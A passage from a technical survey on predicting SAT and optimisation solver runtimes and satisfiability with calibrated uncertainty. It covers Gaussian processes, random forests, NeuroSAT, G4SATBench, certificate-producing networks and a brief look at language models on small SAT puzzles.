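
and predicts wᵀx for a new instance with features x. The small constant ε discourages large weights. To fit curved relationships, the SATzilla version picks up to 30 features, adds the products of all pairs and keeps up to 20 of the resulting terms.

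Products of features can cause large errors on unusual instances, since a feature ten times its normal size has a square a hundred times its normal size. On a mixed collection of optimisation problems, a few absurd predictions raised the typical error of ridge regression to 270 million orders of magnitude. Wrong predictions that look plausible are more dangerous, because users can't dismiss them on sight and have to rely on the stated variance.

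### Two ways to get a variance

A Gaussian process predicts the runtime of a new instance from those of similar training instances. Hutter and colleagues measure the similarity of two instances by

k(x, x′) = exp(−Σ λₗ (xₗ − x′ₗ)²),

which is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart. The fitted λₗ determine how much each feature counts. Let K hold the similarities between training instances, k\* those between the new instance and each training instance, and σ² the noise variance. Then

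mean = k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

variance = 1 + σ² − k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k\*.

With a single training instance, the predictive mean and variance reduce to ky/(1 + σ²) and 1 + σ² − k²/(1 + σ²). Suppose σ² is 0.1 and the training instance has a log runtime 1.5 above average. For a new instance with similarity 0.95, the model predicts 1.30 above average with a standard deviation of 0.53. At similarity 0.1, it predicts 0.14 above average with a standard deviation of 1.04, so the training instance barely affects the prediction.

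A random forest averages the predictions of a set of regression trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to an instance, such as whether it has more than 5,000 clauses, until the instance reaches a leaf. The tree then predicts the average log runtime of the training instances in that leaf. Hutter and colleagues use ten trees, which differ because each split considers a random half of the features.

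They also store the variance of the training runtimes in each leaf, rounded up to at least 0.01. If tree b gives mean μ_b and variance σ_b², and μ is the average of the B tree means, the forest's predictive variance is

σ² = (1/B) Σ σ_b² + (1/B) Σ (μ_b − μ)².

The first term is the average variance within leaves, and the second is the variance of the tree means. Suppose three trees have means of 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0 and variances of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.09. The forest's mean is 1.4, or 25 seconds. The average variance within leaves is 0.17/3 = 0.057, and the variance of the means is 0.56/3 = 0.187. Their sum is 0.243, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.49, or roughly a factor of 3 in runtime. If log runtimes follow a normal distribution, the actual runtime will be between 8 and 78 seconds about two-thirds of the time.

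The variance also affects the expected runtime. Converting a mean log runtime back to seconds gives the median runtime, here 25 seconds, but the average is higher because of the long right tail. For a log variance of 0.243, the average is 1.9 times the median, or 48 seconds. If the correct variance were twice that, the average would be 91 seconds. A user who compares expected runtimes can therefore make the wrong choice because of an error in the variance alone.

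### Accuracy on single and mixed sets

Hutter and colleagues put a draft of their study online in 2012 and published it in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2014. They describe it as covering 11 algorithms and 35 instance distributions, but the 35 are pairings of an algorithm with a set of instances. There are 17 different sets, some of which are unions of others. The sets cover SAT, the travelling salesperson problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities) and mixed integer programming (optimising a linear quantity when some variables must be whole numbers).

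The main measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE) of predicted log runtime. For the solver MiniSat on a mix of industrial, handmade and random competition formulas, the forest's RMSE was 0.47, which corresponds to a factor of just under 3 in runtime. The log runtimes had a standard deviation of 1.8, so the features explained more than 90% of their variance. For Gurobi, a commercial solver, on a diverse set of mixed integer programs, the RMSE was 1.17, a factor of 15.

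The forest had its clearest advantage on mixed sets. On software verification formulas alone, its RMSE for MiniSat was 0.08, compared with 0.10 for a Gaussian process. On hardware verification formulas, the RMSEs were 0.19 and 0.34. If each formula in the pooled set had been predicted by the model fitted to its own set, the RMSE would have been about 0.15 for the forests and 0.26 for the Gaussian processes. Models fitted to the pooled set had RMSEs of 0.17 and 0.52, so pooling barely affected the forest but doubled the Gaussian process's error. Hutter and colleagues explain that trees can model different parts of the data separately, while in the other methods distant data have more influence on each prediction. On homogeneous sets of random travelling salesperson problems, ridge regression and the Gaussian process did slightly better than the forest.

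Good features can be slow to compute. On industrial formulas, all 138 took 231 seconds on average and about 6,000 seconds at worst, while MiniSat itself averaged 1,146 seconds with runs stopped after an hour. Using only the features that are quick to compute reduced the average feature time to 24 seconds and increased the forest's RMSE only from 0.52 to 0.57.

These errors provide limited evidence of accuracy on new families for two reasons. First, the test instances came from the same sets as the training instances, as in the tests of LMPick. Later tests held out whole suites. Second, the main experiments counted a run stopped after an hour as having taken exactly an hour, whereas later likelihoods treat the hour as a lower bound. At least about half of MiniSat's runs in the competition mix reached the limit, and a model can score well on these by predicting one hour, however much longer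 the solver would have needed.

### How good the variances were

The main paper scores only mean predictions. Scores for the variances are in a separate document, *Online Appendix for AIJ Article “Algorithm Runtime Prediction”* (Hutter, Xu and colleagues, 2013), which gives log likelihoods for the forest and for an approximate Gaussian process. In the table below they have the opposite sign, which makes them log scores as defined earlier, so lower is better. They can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1. (The formula in the main paper omits the term that penalizes wide predictions, but some of the reported values would be impossible without it, so the calculation must have included it.)

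The last column, calculated for comparison, is the score the forest would have got if its predicted standard deviation had equalled its RMSE for every instance. For a normal distribution, this score is 1.42 + ln(RMSE).

| Solver and instances | RMSE, Gaussian process / forest | Log score, Gaussian process / forest | Forest with constant width |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniSat, competition mix | 0.92 / 0.47 | 4.78 / 0.33 | 0.66 |
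| MiniSat, software verification | 0.10 / 0.08 | 4.83 / −0.20 | −1.11 |
| MiniSat, software and hardware | 0.52 / 0.17 | 6.64 / −0.12 | −0.35 |
| CPLEX, diverse integer programs | 1.00 / 0.64 | 8.06 / 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Gurobi, diverse integer programs | 1.26 / 1.17 | 18.09 / 2.36 | 1.58 |
| LK-H, random city maps | 0.61 / 0.67 | 46.04 / 1.16 | 1.02 |

(CPLEX is another commercial solver for integer programs, and LK-H is a local search solver for the travelling salesperson problem.)

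The forest scored better than the Gaussian process in 34 of the 35 pairings. Hutter and colleagues call the results for confidence qualitatively similar to those for the means, but in the LK-H row the Gaussian process had the lower RMSE and a far worse log score. A predictor with the same RMSE would score 46 if it gave a standard deviation of about 0.06 for every instance. That standard deviation implies accuracy to within about 15%, while the typical error was a factor of 4. The Gaussian process was therefore badly overconfident even on familiar instances.

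One possible reason is that the approximation fitted the similarity measure to only 300 training instances. However, the same kind of model did much better at predicting runtimes for untested parameter settings of a solver on a single instance. Hutter and colleagues report log scores close to the forest's on that task, all between −0.1 and 0.82. The poor performance seems to come from predicting across instances with many features.

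The forest's instance-specific variances improved on the constant-width baseline in about two-thirds of the pairings. One of these was the competition mix, where some instances were presumably much easier to predict than others. On software verification, a familiar set, the variances were too large, so the forest was underconfident. The floor on leaf variances keeps its predicted standard deviations from falling below 0.1, so a log score of −0.20 with an RMSE of 0.08 is possible only if the typical predicted value was above 0.2. For Gurobi, also on a familiar set, the forest was overconfident. Its score was so far below the baseline's that overly large variances can't explain the gap, so some of them must have been too small.

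### Beyond the training range

Every threshold in a regression tree lies between two values that the feature took in training. If the training formulas have 100 to 300 variables, a new formula with 600 reaches the same leaf in each tree as an otherwise identical formula with 300, so the forest predicts the same mean and variance for both. The forest's mean prediction also can't exceed the largest runtime in the training data, so a forest trained on runs capped at an hour never predicts more than an hour.

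Hutter and colleagues choose each threshold at random between the two neighbouring training values, and say that this makes the variance grow with distance from the data. This works in gaps between training values, but there are no thresholds beyond the largest value, so the trees can all make the same wrong prediction there.

A Gaussian process with this kernel instead returns to its default mean, typically the training average, and its prior variance of 1 + σ² for instances far from all the training data. This happens because the kernel is stationary, so similarity depends only on the difference between two feature vectors, and it falls to zero when that difference is large.

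For example, suppose the 600-variable formula takes 10,000 seconds, a log runtime of 4. Three trees predict 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, each with a variance of 0.04. The Gaussian process has reverted to predicting the training average of 1.5, with a variance of 1.1.

| | Predicted runtime | Standard deviation (log scale) | Stated chance of finishing in 10 minutes | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 126 s | 0.22 | 99.9% | 38 |
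| Gaussian process | 32 s | 1.05 | 89% | 3.8 |

The Gaussian process has a better log score than the forest despite its worse point prediction. A user who starts the solver only when the predicted chance of finishing in ten minutes is at least 95% would waste ten minutes using the forest, but would not start the solver using the Gaussian process. The Gaussian process's estimate of 89% is still far too high, because the prior variance reflects how much runtimes differed in the training data, and a new family can be harder than anything there. An approximation that gives variances as small as those for LK-H would also lose much of this advantage.

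### New families that look familiar

When a new family has feature values inside the training range, neither model is likely to make much wider predictions for it. Once a Gaussian process has been fitted, its variance depends on the features of the training instances but not on their runtimes, so an instance close to many training instances gets a small variance even if its runtime is very different from theirs. In a forest, the new instance falls into typical leaves and gets their variances. Such a shift in the relation between features and runtime cannot be detected from the features alone.

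A model may miss a difference between training and new formulas even when the features could capture it. Hutter and colleagues discard features that have the same value for every training instance. If no training formula contains a two-variable clause, for example, they drop the feature that measures the share of such clauses, because it is always zero. The model then can't distinguish a new formula full of two-variable clauses from one with none. They also replace missing feature values with the training average, including values that are missing because the feature took too long to compute. An unusually large formula may therefore get average values for the features that its size made too slow to compute. A Gaussian process can also fit a λ near zero to a feature that hardly mattered in training, and even a huge change in that feature then has little effect on the prediction.

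Solving a few instances from the new family directly tests the predicted variances. If they are right, the squared error divided by the predicted variance should average about 1. Suppose the forest predicts 25 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.49, as in the earlier example, and the first few formulas each take about 1,000 seconds. The ratio is then about 10 each time, so a handful of runs is enough to show that something is wrong, though smaller errors take more runs to detect.

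### Weighting two models by satisfiability

In 2007, Xu and colleagues proposed hierarchical hardness models for SAT. Like the later LMPick, these combine separate runtime models for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, using a classifier's probability that the formula is satisfiable. The models are separate because a complete solver can stop as soon as it finds a solution, but has to rule out every assignment when there is none.

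In the simplest version, if the models predict log runtimes m₁ for satisfiable and m₀ for unsatisfiable formulas, the combined prediction is

m = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀.

An error of δ in p changes the prediction by δ(m₁ − m₀), so the same miscalibration has a larger effect the more the two models disagree, and none when they agree. Suppose they predict 10 seconds and 1,000 seconds, so that m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 3 in log₁₀ seconds. With p = 0.8, the combined prediction is 1.4, or about 25 seconds. If the right probability is 0.31, as in the earlier label-shift example, the prediction should be 2.38, or about 240 seconds. The runtime estimate is almost ten times too low, even though both runtime models are exactly right.

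The classifier's probability affects the variance too. By the same rule as for the forest, the combined variance is the weighted average of the two models' variances plus p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)². An overconfident classifier therefore makes the runtime prediction overconfident as well:

| Probability of satisfiability | Combined prediction | Standard deviation from not knowing satisfiability | Expected seconds |
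|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 s | 0.20 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 25 s | 0.80 | 208 |
| 0.31 | 240 s | 0.92 | 693 |

The last column averages 10 and 1,000 seconds directly, as LMPick does with its predicted times. If the classifier outputs 0.99 when the correct probability is 0.8, the expected time is about ten times too low.

### One run or many

In all these models, a solver's runtime on an instance is a single number. Hurley and O'Sullivan (2015), in *Statistical Regimes and Runtime Prediction*, tested this assumption by running solvers 100 times on each instance. Not every solver accepts a random seed, so they varied the runs of the three leading solvers from the 2014 SAT Competition by renaming the variables and reordering the clauses, which leaves the formula logically the same.

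The three leading solvers in the competition solved 231, 228 and 226 of 300 industrial formulas. Hurley and O'Sullivan ran them again repeatedly, with a shorter time limit and different hardware, and the second-place solver solved the most on average. They conclude that any order of the three was possible. This is slightly too strong for their repeated runs, because the 95% ranges of the best and worst solvers, 166 to 176 and 152 to 165, don't overlap.

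They also ran MiniSat on 1,676 industrial formulas from earlier competitions. On one hardware verification formula, its runtime ranged from 8 seconds to the one-hour limit, with a median of 94 seconds. Hutter and colleagues had recorded a runtime of one hour for this formula. On another formula, the median was 2,592 seconds and the recorded value was 306 seconds.

Hurley and O'Sullivan then trained forests with the same settings as Hutter and colleagues, using different summaries of the 100 runs. The errors below are on the scale log₁₀(1 + runtime), which gives less weight to differences below a second, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

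| Trained on | RMSE for one random run | RMSE for the median | RMSE for the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random run | 0.701 | 0.669 | 0.739 |
| Median | 0.692 | 0.638 | 0.722 |
| Shortest run | 0.823 | 0.807 | 1.006 |

They call using a single run fundamentally flawed. For predicting the median, though, training on a single random run was only slightly worse than training on medians, perhaps because much of the randomness averages out over many formulas. The table also allows a rough estimate of how much error comes from randomness between runs. A forest trained on medians had a squared error of 0.407 when predicting medians and 0.479 when predicting single runs. If a run's deviation from its median is unrelated to the forest's error, randomness accounts for the difference, about 15% of the squared error for single runs, and most of the uncertainty came from what the model didn't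 know about the formulas.

The average hides large differences between formulas, which affect whether restarting saves time. The hardware formula with a median of 94 seconds had a mean of at least 1,294 seconds, since some runs reached the limit. By the restart formula from the previous section, restarting at the exact median of 94.4 seconds would reduce the mean to at most 94.4/0.5 ≈ 189 seconds. On another formula, MiniSat had a similar median of 127 seconds, but its runs took between 53 and 628 seconds, with a mean of 154. Restarting at the median would raise that mean to at least 180 seconds, so it is better to let the runs finish.

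A forest trained on one run per formula could put two formulas with different runtime distributions in the same leaf and give them the same mean and variance. That variance might be right on average over the leaf, but the user could not use it to decide which formula to restart. Hurley and O'Sullivan suggest predicting statistics or parameters of each instance's runtime distribution instead.

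## Satisfiability classifiers and their confidence, 2012 to 2026

LMPick and the hierarchical hardness models both estimated the probability that a formula is satisfiable, but only as a step towards predicting runtime. In *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012) studied such a classifier for its own sake, testing it on random 3-SAT formulas whose satisfiability can't be predicted from the most obvious feature, the number of clauses per variable.

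### Random 3-SAT at the threshold

The threshold between mostly satisfiable and mostly unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formulas lies at about 4.26 clauses per variable. Researchers call the change there the phase transition, and it gets steeper as formulas grow. Solvers take longest near it because formulas with fewer clauses usually have many solutions, and formulas with more clauses usually contain a contradiction that a solver finds early. Xu and colleagues place the point where half the formulas with v variables are satisfiable at

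c = 4.258 · v + 58.26 · v^(−2/3)

clauses. The second term matters only for small formulas. The ratio is 5.5 at 10 variables, 4.29 at 100 and 4.26 at 600.

A predictor can do very well away from the threshold just by counting clauses, but at the threshold the base rate is one half, so a constant guess is right half the time. Removing a small share of the clauses from large formulas makes most of them satisfiable. This changes the base rate, so a classifier fitted at the threshold would then need at least the label-shift correction described earlier.

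Xu and colleagues generated 1,000 formulas at the threshold for each of 21 sizes, from 100 to 600 variables. A complete solver finished too quickly to time accurately at 100 variables, but took a median of ten hours at 600. It failed to finish on 119 of the largest formulas, which Xu and colleagues counted as unsatisfiable because a local search solver had found no solution either.

An earlier classifier from the same group had reached 86% on 400-variable formulas, but some of its features came from short solver runs, which could solve a formula outright. Xu and colleagues instead used 61 features that can be computed without any chance of solving the formula. Some describe the graph of variables and clauses, or the balance between negated and unnegated variables. Others come from a linear programming relaxation, a version of the problem in which variables may take any value between 0 and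 1.

The classifier was a forest of 99 decision trees. It predicted by majority vote, and the share of trees voting "satisfiable" was its predicted probability that the formula was satisfiable. When tested on formulas of the same size as the training formulas, its accuracy was 69% at 100 variables, 68% at 200, 72% at 400 and 73% at 600. Its highest accuracy was 76%, at 575 variables. It mistook satisfiable formulas for unsatisfiable ones about as often as the reverse.

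### From 100 variables to 600

Xu and colleagues also trained a forest on a separate set of 25,000 formulas with 100 variables and tested it on all the larger sizes. It did about as well as the forests trained at each size, and often better. (Those had only 600 training formulas each.)

The forest benefited from a step before each test, in which Xu and colleagues rescaled the features so that their mean and standard deviation on formulas of the new size matched those in training. This requires many formulas from the new distribution, though not their answers. A random generator can easily supply them, but someone with a single hardware formula from an unknown source cannot estimate the mean and standard deviation. The generator and the base rate also stayed the same, so the test covers only a change of size within one family.

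The best evidence about confidence comes from a much simpler model, a single decision tree with two features and three leaves that Xu and colleagues trained on the same 25,000 formulas. The first split uses how far each variable's value in the relaxation is from a whole number. If these distances vary a lot between variables, the tree predicts "satisfiable". Otherwise, the second split uses the balance of each variable's negated and unnegated occurrences. The tree predicts "unsatisfiable" if most variables are roughly balanced and "satisfiable" if they aren't.

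| Leaf | Prediction | Share correct across the 21 sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Distances vary a lot | Satisfiable | 60–70% |
| Distances vary little, signs balanced | Unsatisfiable | 70–80% |
| Distances vary little, signs unbalanced | Satisfiable | About 50% |

If the tree stated confidences of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.5 for its three leaves, none would be off by more than about five percentage points at any size, so its ECE would be at most about 0.05. Confidence can therefore stay calibrated across a sixfold increase in size, at least for a crude model within one rescaled family.

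The evidence about the forest's votes is weaker. For 200 and 500 variables, Xu and colleagues plot how often the forest was right at each vote share. It was almost always right when the trees nearly all agreed, and right about half the time when they were evenly split. The plots show that the votes rank formulas sensibly, but they don't establish that 70 votes out of 99 mean a 71% chance, because a vote share measures agreement among trees grown from overlapping data. A user could refit the votes to observed frequencies, for instance by Platt scaling, which a later section explains. Both plots use test formulas of the same size as the training formulas, so they don't cover the forest trained on 100-variable formulas and applied to larger ones.

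The confident predictions were also less useful than they appear, because the formulas on which the trees agreed tended to be ones the solver finished quickly. A user who accepted only confident predictions and ran the solver on the rest would avoid the short runs but still have to do many of the long ones.

### How NeuroSAT works

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, replaced hand-made features with a graph neural network called NeuroSAT. Its input is a graph with one node for each clause and one for each literal (a variable or its negation). One type of edge joins each literal to every clause that contains it, and another joins each literal to its negation. For example, the formula "(a or b) and (not a or b)" has two clause nodes and four literal nodes. The node for b has edges to both clauses and to "not b", which has no other edges.

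The computation has five steps:

1. Every literal node starts with the same vector of 128 numbers, and every clause node starts with another.
2. Each clause node adds up messages computed from the vectors of its literals and updates its own vector.
3. Each literal node adds up messages from its clauses, combines the sum with the vector of its negation, and updates its own vector.
4. After 26 rounds of steps 2 and 3, a small network turns each literal's vector into a single number, the literal's vote.
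5. The average vote y gives the probability of "satisfiable" as 1/(1 + e^(−y)).

An average vote of −1 gives a probability of 0.27, 0 gives 0.5, and 4 gives 0.98. Training adjusts the functions that compute the messages, updates and votes. Nodes of the same kind share these functions, so a trained network accepts formulas of any size and can run for any number of rounds. Renaming variables or reordering clauses does not change its output, whereas Hurley and O'Sullivan used those same changes to vary a solver's runtime.

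The training formulas came in pairs that differ in one literal, out of about a thousand when there are 40 variables. The generator, called SR, adds random clauses one at a time until the formula becomes unsatisfiable. Every assignment that satisfied the earlier clauses then makes every literal in the last clause false. Negating any one of those literals makes the last clause true under these assignments, so the formula becomes satisfiable.

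Selsam and colleagues designed the pairs to keep the network from relying on crude statistics such as the number of clauses, which are identical within a pair. The design also fixes the base rate at one half. Training used the log score, so it rewarded correct probabilities, but only for formulas drawn this way.

After training on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, NeuroSAT classified 85% of new 40-variable formulas correctly. It was right on 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones.

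### Confidence before and after a solution

Selsam and colleagues examined NeuroSAT's votes round by round. On a satisfiable formula, nearly all literals start with weak votes for "unsatisfiable". A few then switch, and suddenly all the votes turn strongly to "satisfiable" and stop changing. By then the literal vectors have formed two clusters, and setting the literals in one cluster to true and the rest to false usually satisfies the formula. Without this switch, the votes stay weakly "unsatisfiable" for as long as the network runs. Selsam and colleagues conclude that NeuroSAT searches for a satisfying assignment and answers "satisfiable" only once it has found one.

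Their own figures support this account in most cases. Given 100 satisfiable and 100 unsatisfiable formulas with 40 variables, NeuroSAT would answer "satisfiable" for 73 of the satisfiable formulas and 4 of the unsatisfiable ones. Selsam and colleagues could extract a working assignment for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, so NeuroSAT had found a solution for about 70 of the 77 formulas it called satisfiable. The four unsatisfiable formulas are clear exceptions, since they have no solution. The network may have been unsure about them, because any average vote above zero counts as "satisfiable". Selsam and colleagues don't break down accuracy by confidence, so their claim about very high confidence rests on the runs they inspected.

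NeuroSAT would classify 123 of the same 200 formulas as unsatisfiable, but 27 of those would be satisfiable. A calibrated network with no information except that it had found no solution should give each of the 123 a 22% chance of being satisfiable. That corresponds to an average vote of about −1.3, which is consistent with NeuroSAT's weak negative votes.

On other formulas, the right probability depends on how many satisfiable ones the network fails to solve. Selsam and colleagues tested NeuroSAT on 200-variable formulas from the same generator. It solved under 10% of the satisfiable ones in the usual 26 rounds, and 25% in about four times as many. They also generated small graphs, with 10 nodes and 17 edges on average, and translated colouring, clique, dominating set and vertex cover problems on them into SAT. Of the resulting 7,200 formulas, 4,888 were satisfiable. NeuroSAT solved 85%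 of these in 512 rounds, although it had never trained on such formulas and they had more than two and a half times as many clauses as its 40-variable test formulas.

That result shows that the network's ability to find solutions transfers. But it leaves out unsatisfiable formulas, so it doesn't measure how well the network tells the two classes apart. The last column of this table includes the unsatisfiable formulas and gives the share of unsolved formulas that are satisfiable.

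| Formulas | Rounds | Satisfiable share of all formulas | Satisfiable formulas solved | Satisfiable share of unsolved formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR, 40 variables | 26 | 50% | 70% | 23% |
| SR, 200 variables | 26 | 50% | Under 10% | Over 47% |
| SR, 200 variables | About 100 | 50% | 25% | 43% |
| Graph problems | 512 | 68% | 85% | 24% |

After 26 rounds on a 200-variable formula, failure to find a solution is almost no evidence that none exists. If the network gave these formulas a 0.22 probability of being satisfiable, that estimate would be about 25 percentage points too low. Selsam and colleagues don't report its outputs on them. Reading a low score as "unsatisfiable" treats the search as finished, when it is closer to a censored run, one stopped before its outcome is known.

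The link between confidence and solutions also depends on the training data. Selsam and colleagues trained the same architecture on pairs of formulas in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three known contradictions, of three to nine clauses each. The resulting network, NeuroUNSAT, was right on every test formula and voted strongly for "unsatisfiable" when it detected a contradiction. As far as they could tell, it had memorized the three patterns. A confident "unsatisfiable" from NeuroUNSAT is therefore evidence that a formula contains one of those patterns, and their absence would be very little evidence about whether a formula from another source is satisfiable.

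### Seven families

*G4SATBench* (Li, Guo and Si, 2023) compared graph neural networks on seven families of formulas. Two are random (SR pairs and 3-SAT at the threshold). Two imitate industrial formulas, one by grouping variables into communities and the other by making some variables much more common than others. The other three encode clique, dominating set and vertex cover problems. Each family has easy, medium and hard levels. The easy and medium levels each have 80,000 satisfiable and 80,000 unsatisfiable training formulas, while the hard level has only test formulas. Easy random formulas have 10 to 40 variables, and medium ones have 40 to 200.

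The first two columns of numbers below show NeuroSAT's accuracy when training and test formulas came from the same family and level. Li and colleagues also trained versions of NeuroSAT to output satisfying assignments, and the next column shows the best result for each family. The last column shows the accuracy of a classifier that answered "satisfiable" for the formulas solved in that best result and "unsatisfiable" for all others.

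| Family | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Satisfiable formulas solved, medium | Accuracy from solving alone, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR pairs | 96.0% | 78.0% | 37.3% | 68.6% |
| Random 3-SAT | 96.3% | 84.9% | 41.6% | 70.8% |
| Communities | 98.8% | 99.6% | 70.8% | 85.4% |
| Uneven popularity | 96.6% | 96.8% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Clique | 97.9% | 89.4% | 56.6% | 78.3% |
| Dominating set | 99.8% | 99.7% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
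| Vertex cover | 99.99% | 99.8% | 96.0% | 98.0% |

The classifiers beat solving alone in every family, by 14 percentage points on formulas with communities. The comparison is rough because the solving networks are separate from the classifiers, but it suggests that the classifiers also use statistical differences between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, which may be absent or reversed in another family. There is also evidence of search on random formulas. Li and colleagues extracted assignments from a satisfiability classifier after each round and found that successive assignments violated fewer clauses, much as in greedy local search. The same network could both search and use statistical differences.

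Li and colleagues then tested NeuroSAT and a second network, GGNN, on families other than the one used for training, and in most cases neither transferred well. Networks trained on SR pairs did better on the other six families, which makes sense if the pairs leave fewer statistical shortcuts to learn. Both networks also had trouble with formulas larger than those in training, and did relatively better on smaller ones.

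The networks' loss of accuracy on larger formulas can be reconciled with the results of Xu and colleagues, whose forest handled formulas with six times as many variables as its training formulas. That forest used rescaled features, and its starting accuracy of about 70% came from two statistics that behave similarly at every size. A network that searches for solutions starts from a higher accuracy, so it can lose more, and it needs more rounds on larger formulas.

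Li and colleagues score satisfiability prediction by accuracy, which doesn't determine calibration. Suppose two networks both answer "unsatisfiable" for every formula in a new family, half of which are satisfiable, so each has an accuracy of 50%. If the first always states a confidence of 0.55, its ECE is 0.05 and its Brier score is 0.25, about the same as if it always stated 0.5. If the second always states 0.99, its ECE and Brier score are both 0.49. A user who accepts only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 would reject every answer from the first network and accept every answer from the second, half of which are wrong.

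Xu, Selsam, Li and their colleagues report transfer results as accuracies or shares of formulas solved, not as ECEs, Brier scores or reliability curves (plots of observed frequency against stated probability). The three-leaf tree comes closest to a measure of calibration, but it was tested only on random 3-SAT. These results therefore leave open how wrong the networks' confidence becomes on a new family of formulas, even where the loss of accuracy is clear.

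### Formulas with built-in answers

Training a classifier on large formulas requires solving them first. Gal, Ascher and Haber (2026), in *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*, avoid this by choosing the answer before building the formula. For a satisfiable formula, they pick an assignment and generate only clauses that it satisfies. For an unsatisfiable one, they pick a few variables and include every possible clause over them. With three variables there are eight such clauses, and any assignment violates one of them. The generator then adds more clauses until the formula's statistics resemble those of a target family.

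Gal and colleagues trained a network on generated formulas and tested it on G4SATBench's 3-SAT formulas. Its classification accuracy on the easy ones rose from near chance as the training set grew to 10,000 formulas. Every unsatisfiable training formula contains the eight-clause block, which random 3-SAT formulas almost never contain. Matching the target's clause statistics doesn't remove this difference. As NeuroUNSAT illustrates, a network could therefore learn to recognize the block and become very confident on generated formulas without learning anything that applies to the target. The improvement on the test formulas suggests that the network learned more than the block, but it doesn't show how reliable its confidence was.

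Most of the experiments measure how many clauses a predicted assignment satisfies, which is a poor guide to satisfiability because an assignment can satisfy nearly every clause of an unsatisfiable formula. After training on 10,000 generated formulas, the NLocalSAT architecture satisfied 99.0% of the clauses in medium satisfiable formulas, which have 513 clauses on average, leaving about five violated. On unsatisfiable formulas it violated 1.6% of the clauses, or about eight. A random assignment satisfies 87.5% of three-literal clauses on average.

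Eriksson, Poesia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers*, note that the accuracy of NeuroSAT and its successors drops quickly on larger formulas. They use a graph neural network to choose which variables a solver should try first. This is less risky because the solver still does the whole search, so a bad prediction on a new family could slow the solver but could not produce a wrong answer. After training on random 3-SAT with 20 to 40 variables, the network reduced the solver's work on formulas five to ten times as large. When trained on medium formulas from all seven G4SATBench families and tested on hard ones, it reduced the work by 10% to 20% on the easier test formulas and had no clear benefit on the others. It also gave no significant gain on industrial formulas from the 2024 SAT competition.

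### Language models on small formulas

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, gave language models random 3-SAT formulas with at most 10 variables and between 1 and 11 clauses per variable. In the main version, each formula becomes a puzzle about ordering food. Each variable is a dish, and each clause is a person who is satisfied if the order includes a dish they like or leaves out one they dislike. The model has to find an order that satisfies everyone, or report that there is none.

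The models did fairly well far from the threshold, but near it the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 fell to about 10%, even though formulas with ten variables have only 1,024 possible assignments. DeepSeek R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, did better near the threshold than the other models on easy formulas. All five models date from early 2025 or before, so these figures don't describe current models.

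Hazra and colleagues suggest that the weaker models may rely on shortcuts, such as associating a long prompt with "unsatisfiable". This shortcut works for random formulas with many clauses, but it would fail on a family of long formulas most of which are satisfiable, as would a fitted classifier that had learned to count clauses.

When asked only whether a solution existed, R1 recognized satisfiable formulas accurately, but it often failed to produce the solution. R1 can therefore correctly answer "yes" without having a satisfying assignment, whereas NeuroSAT has one for most of its correct "yes" answers. R1's "no" answers can also be wrong. In some traces it stopped before exploring every branch, and in others it overlooked a clause. In one example, both R1 and GPT-4o declared a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. The experiments scored answers, not stated probabilities, so they provide no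 evidence about calibration on either side of the threshold.

### Answers that can be checked

Anyone can check a proposed assignment by confirming that each clause contains at least one true literal. If the assignment passes, the formula is satisfiable, whatever its family and however poor the predictor that proposed the assignment. NeuroSAT answers that come with a passing assignment therefore need no calibration.

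A claim that a formula is unsatisfiable needs a different certificate, such as a resolution proof. The clauses "C or x" and "D or not x" together imply "C or D", because C must hold if x is false and D must hold if x is true. A proof repeats this step until it reaches the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. For example, if a formula contains the clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b", the first two give "a", the last two give "not a", and these two results give the empty clause.

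Ghanem, Schmitt and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Better Representations From Less Data For Propositional Satisfiability*, built NeuRes, a network that searches for a certificate, either a satisfying assignment or a resolution proof of unsatisfiability. It computes vectors for literals and clauses much as NeuroSAT does. At each step, it picks two clauses to resolve, adds the result to the formula, and proposes a truth assignment. A conventional program checks both the assignment and the proof. The run ends with a valid assignment, the empty clause or a timeout. Ghanem and colleagues trained NeuRes on SR formulas with 10 to 40 variables, using proofs and assignments from an ordinary solver. They report higher accuracy than NeuroSAT's, with thousands of training formulas instead of millions.

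NeuRes is a selective predictor that answers only when it has a checked certificate, rather than when its confidence passes a threshold. If the network chooses clauses badly on a new family of problems, more runs will time out, but its answers will still be correct. With NeuroSAT, the same decline would produce more low scores that a user might mistake for proof of unsatisfiability.

Some explanations of an answer are not usable as certificates. Ghanem and colleagues point out that a predicted unsatisfiable core, a set of clauses supposed to contain the contradiction, can be as hard to verify as the original formula is to solve. The compact proofs that modern solvers produce can also take longer to check than to find. Any certificate is available only after a successful search, so someone deciding whether to start or continue that search still has to rely on a probability.

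## Neural predictions of whole runtime distributions, 2017 to 2020

The restart formula needs F(t), the chance that a run with a new seed finishes by time t, for every t up to the cutoff. A few researchers had already predicted such distributions in two steps, fitting a standard distribution to the runs of each training instance and then training regression models to predict that distribution's parameters from the instance's features. Eggensperger and colleagues replaced the two steps with a single neural network, DistNet, which they trained directly to maximize the likelihood of the observed runtimes.

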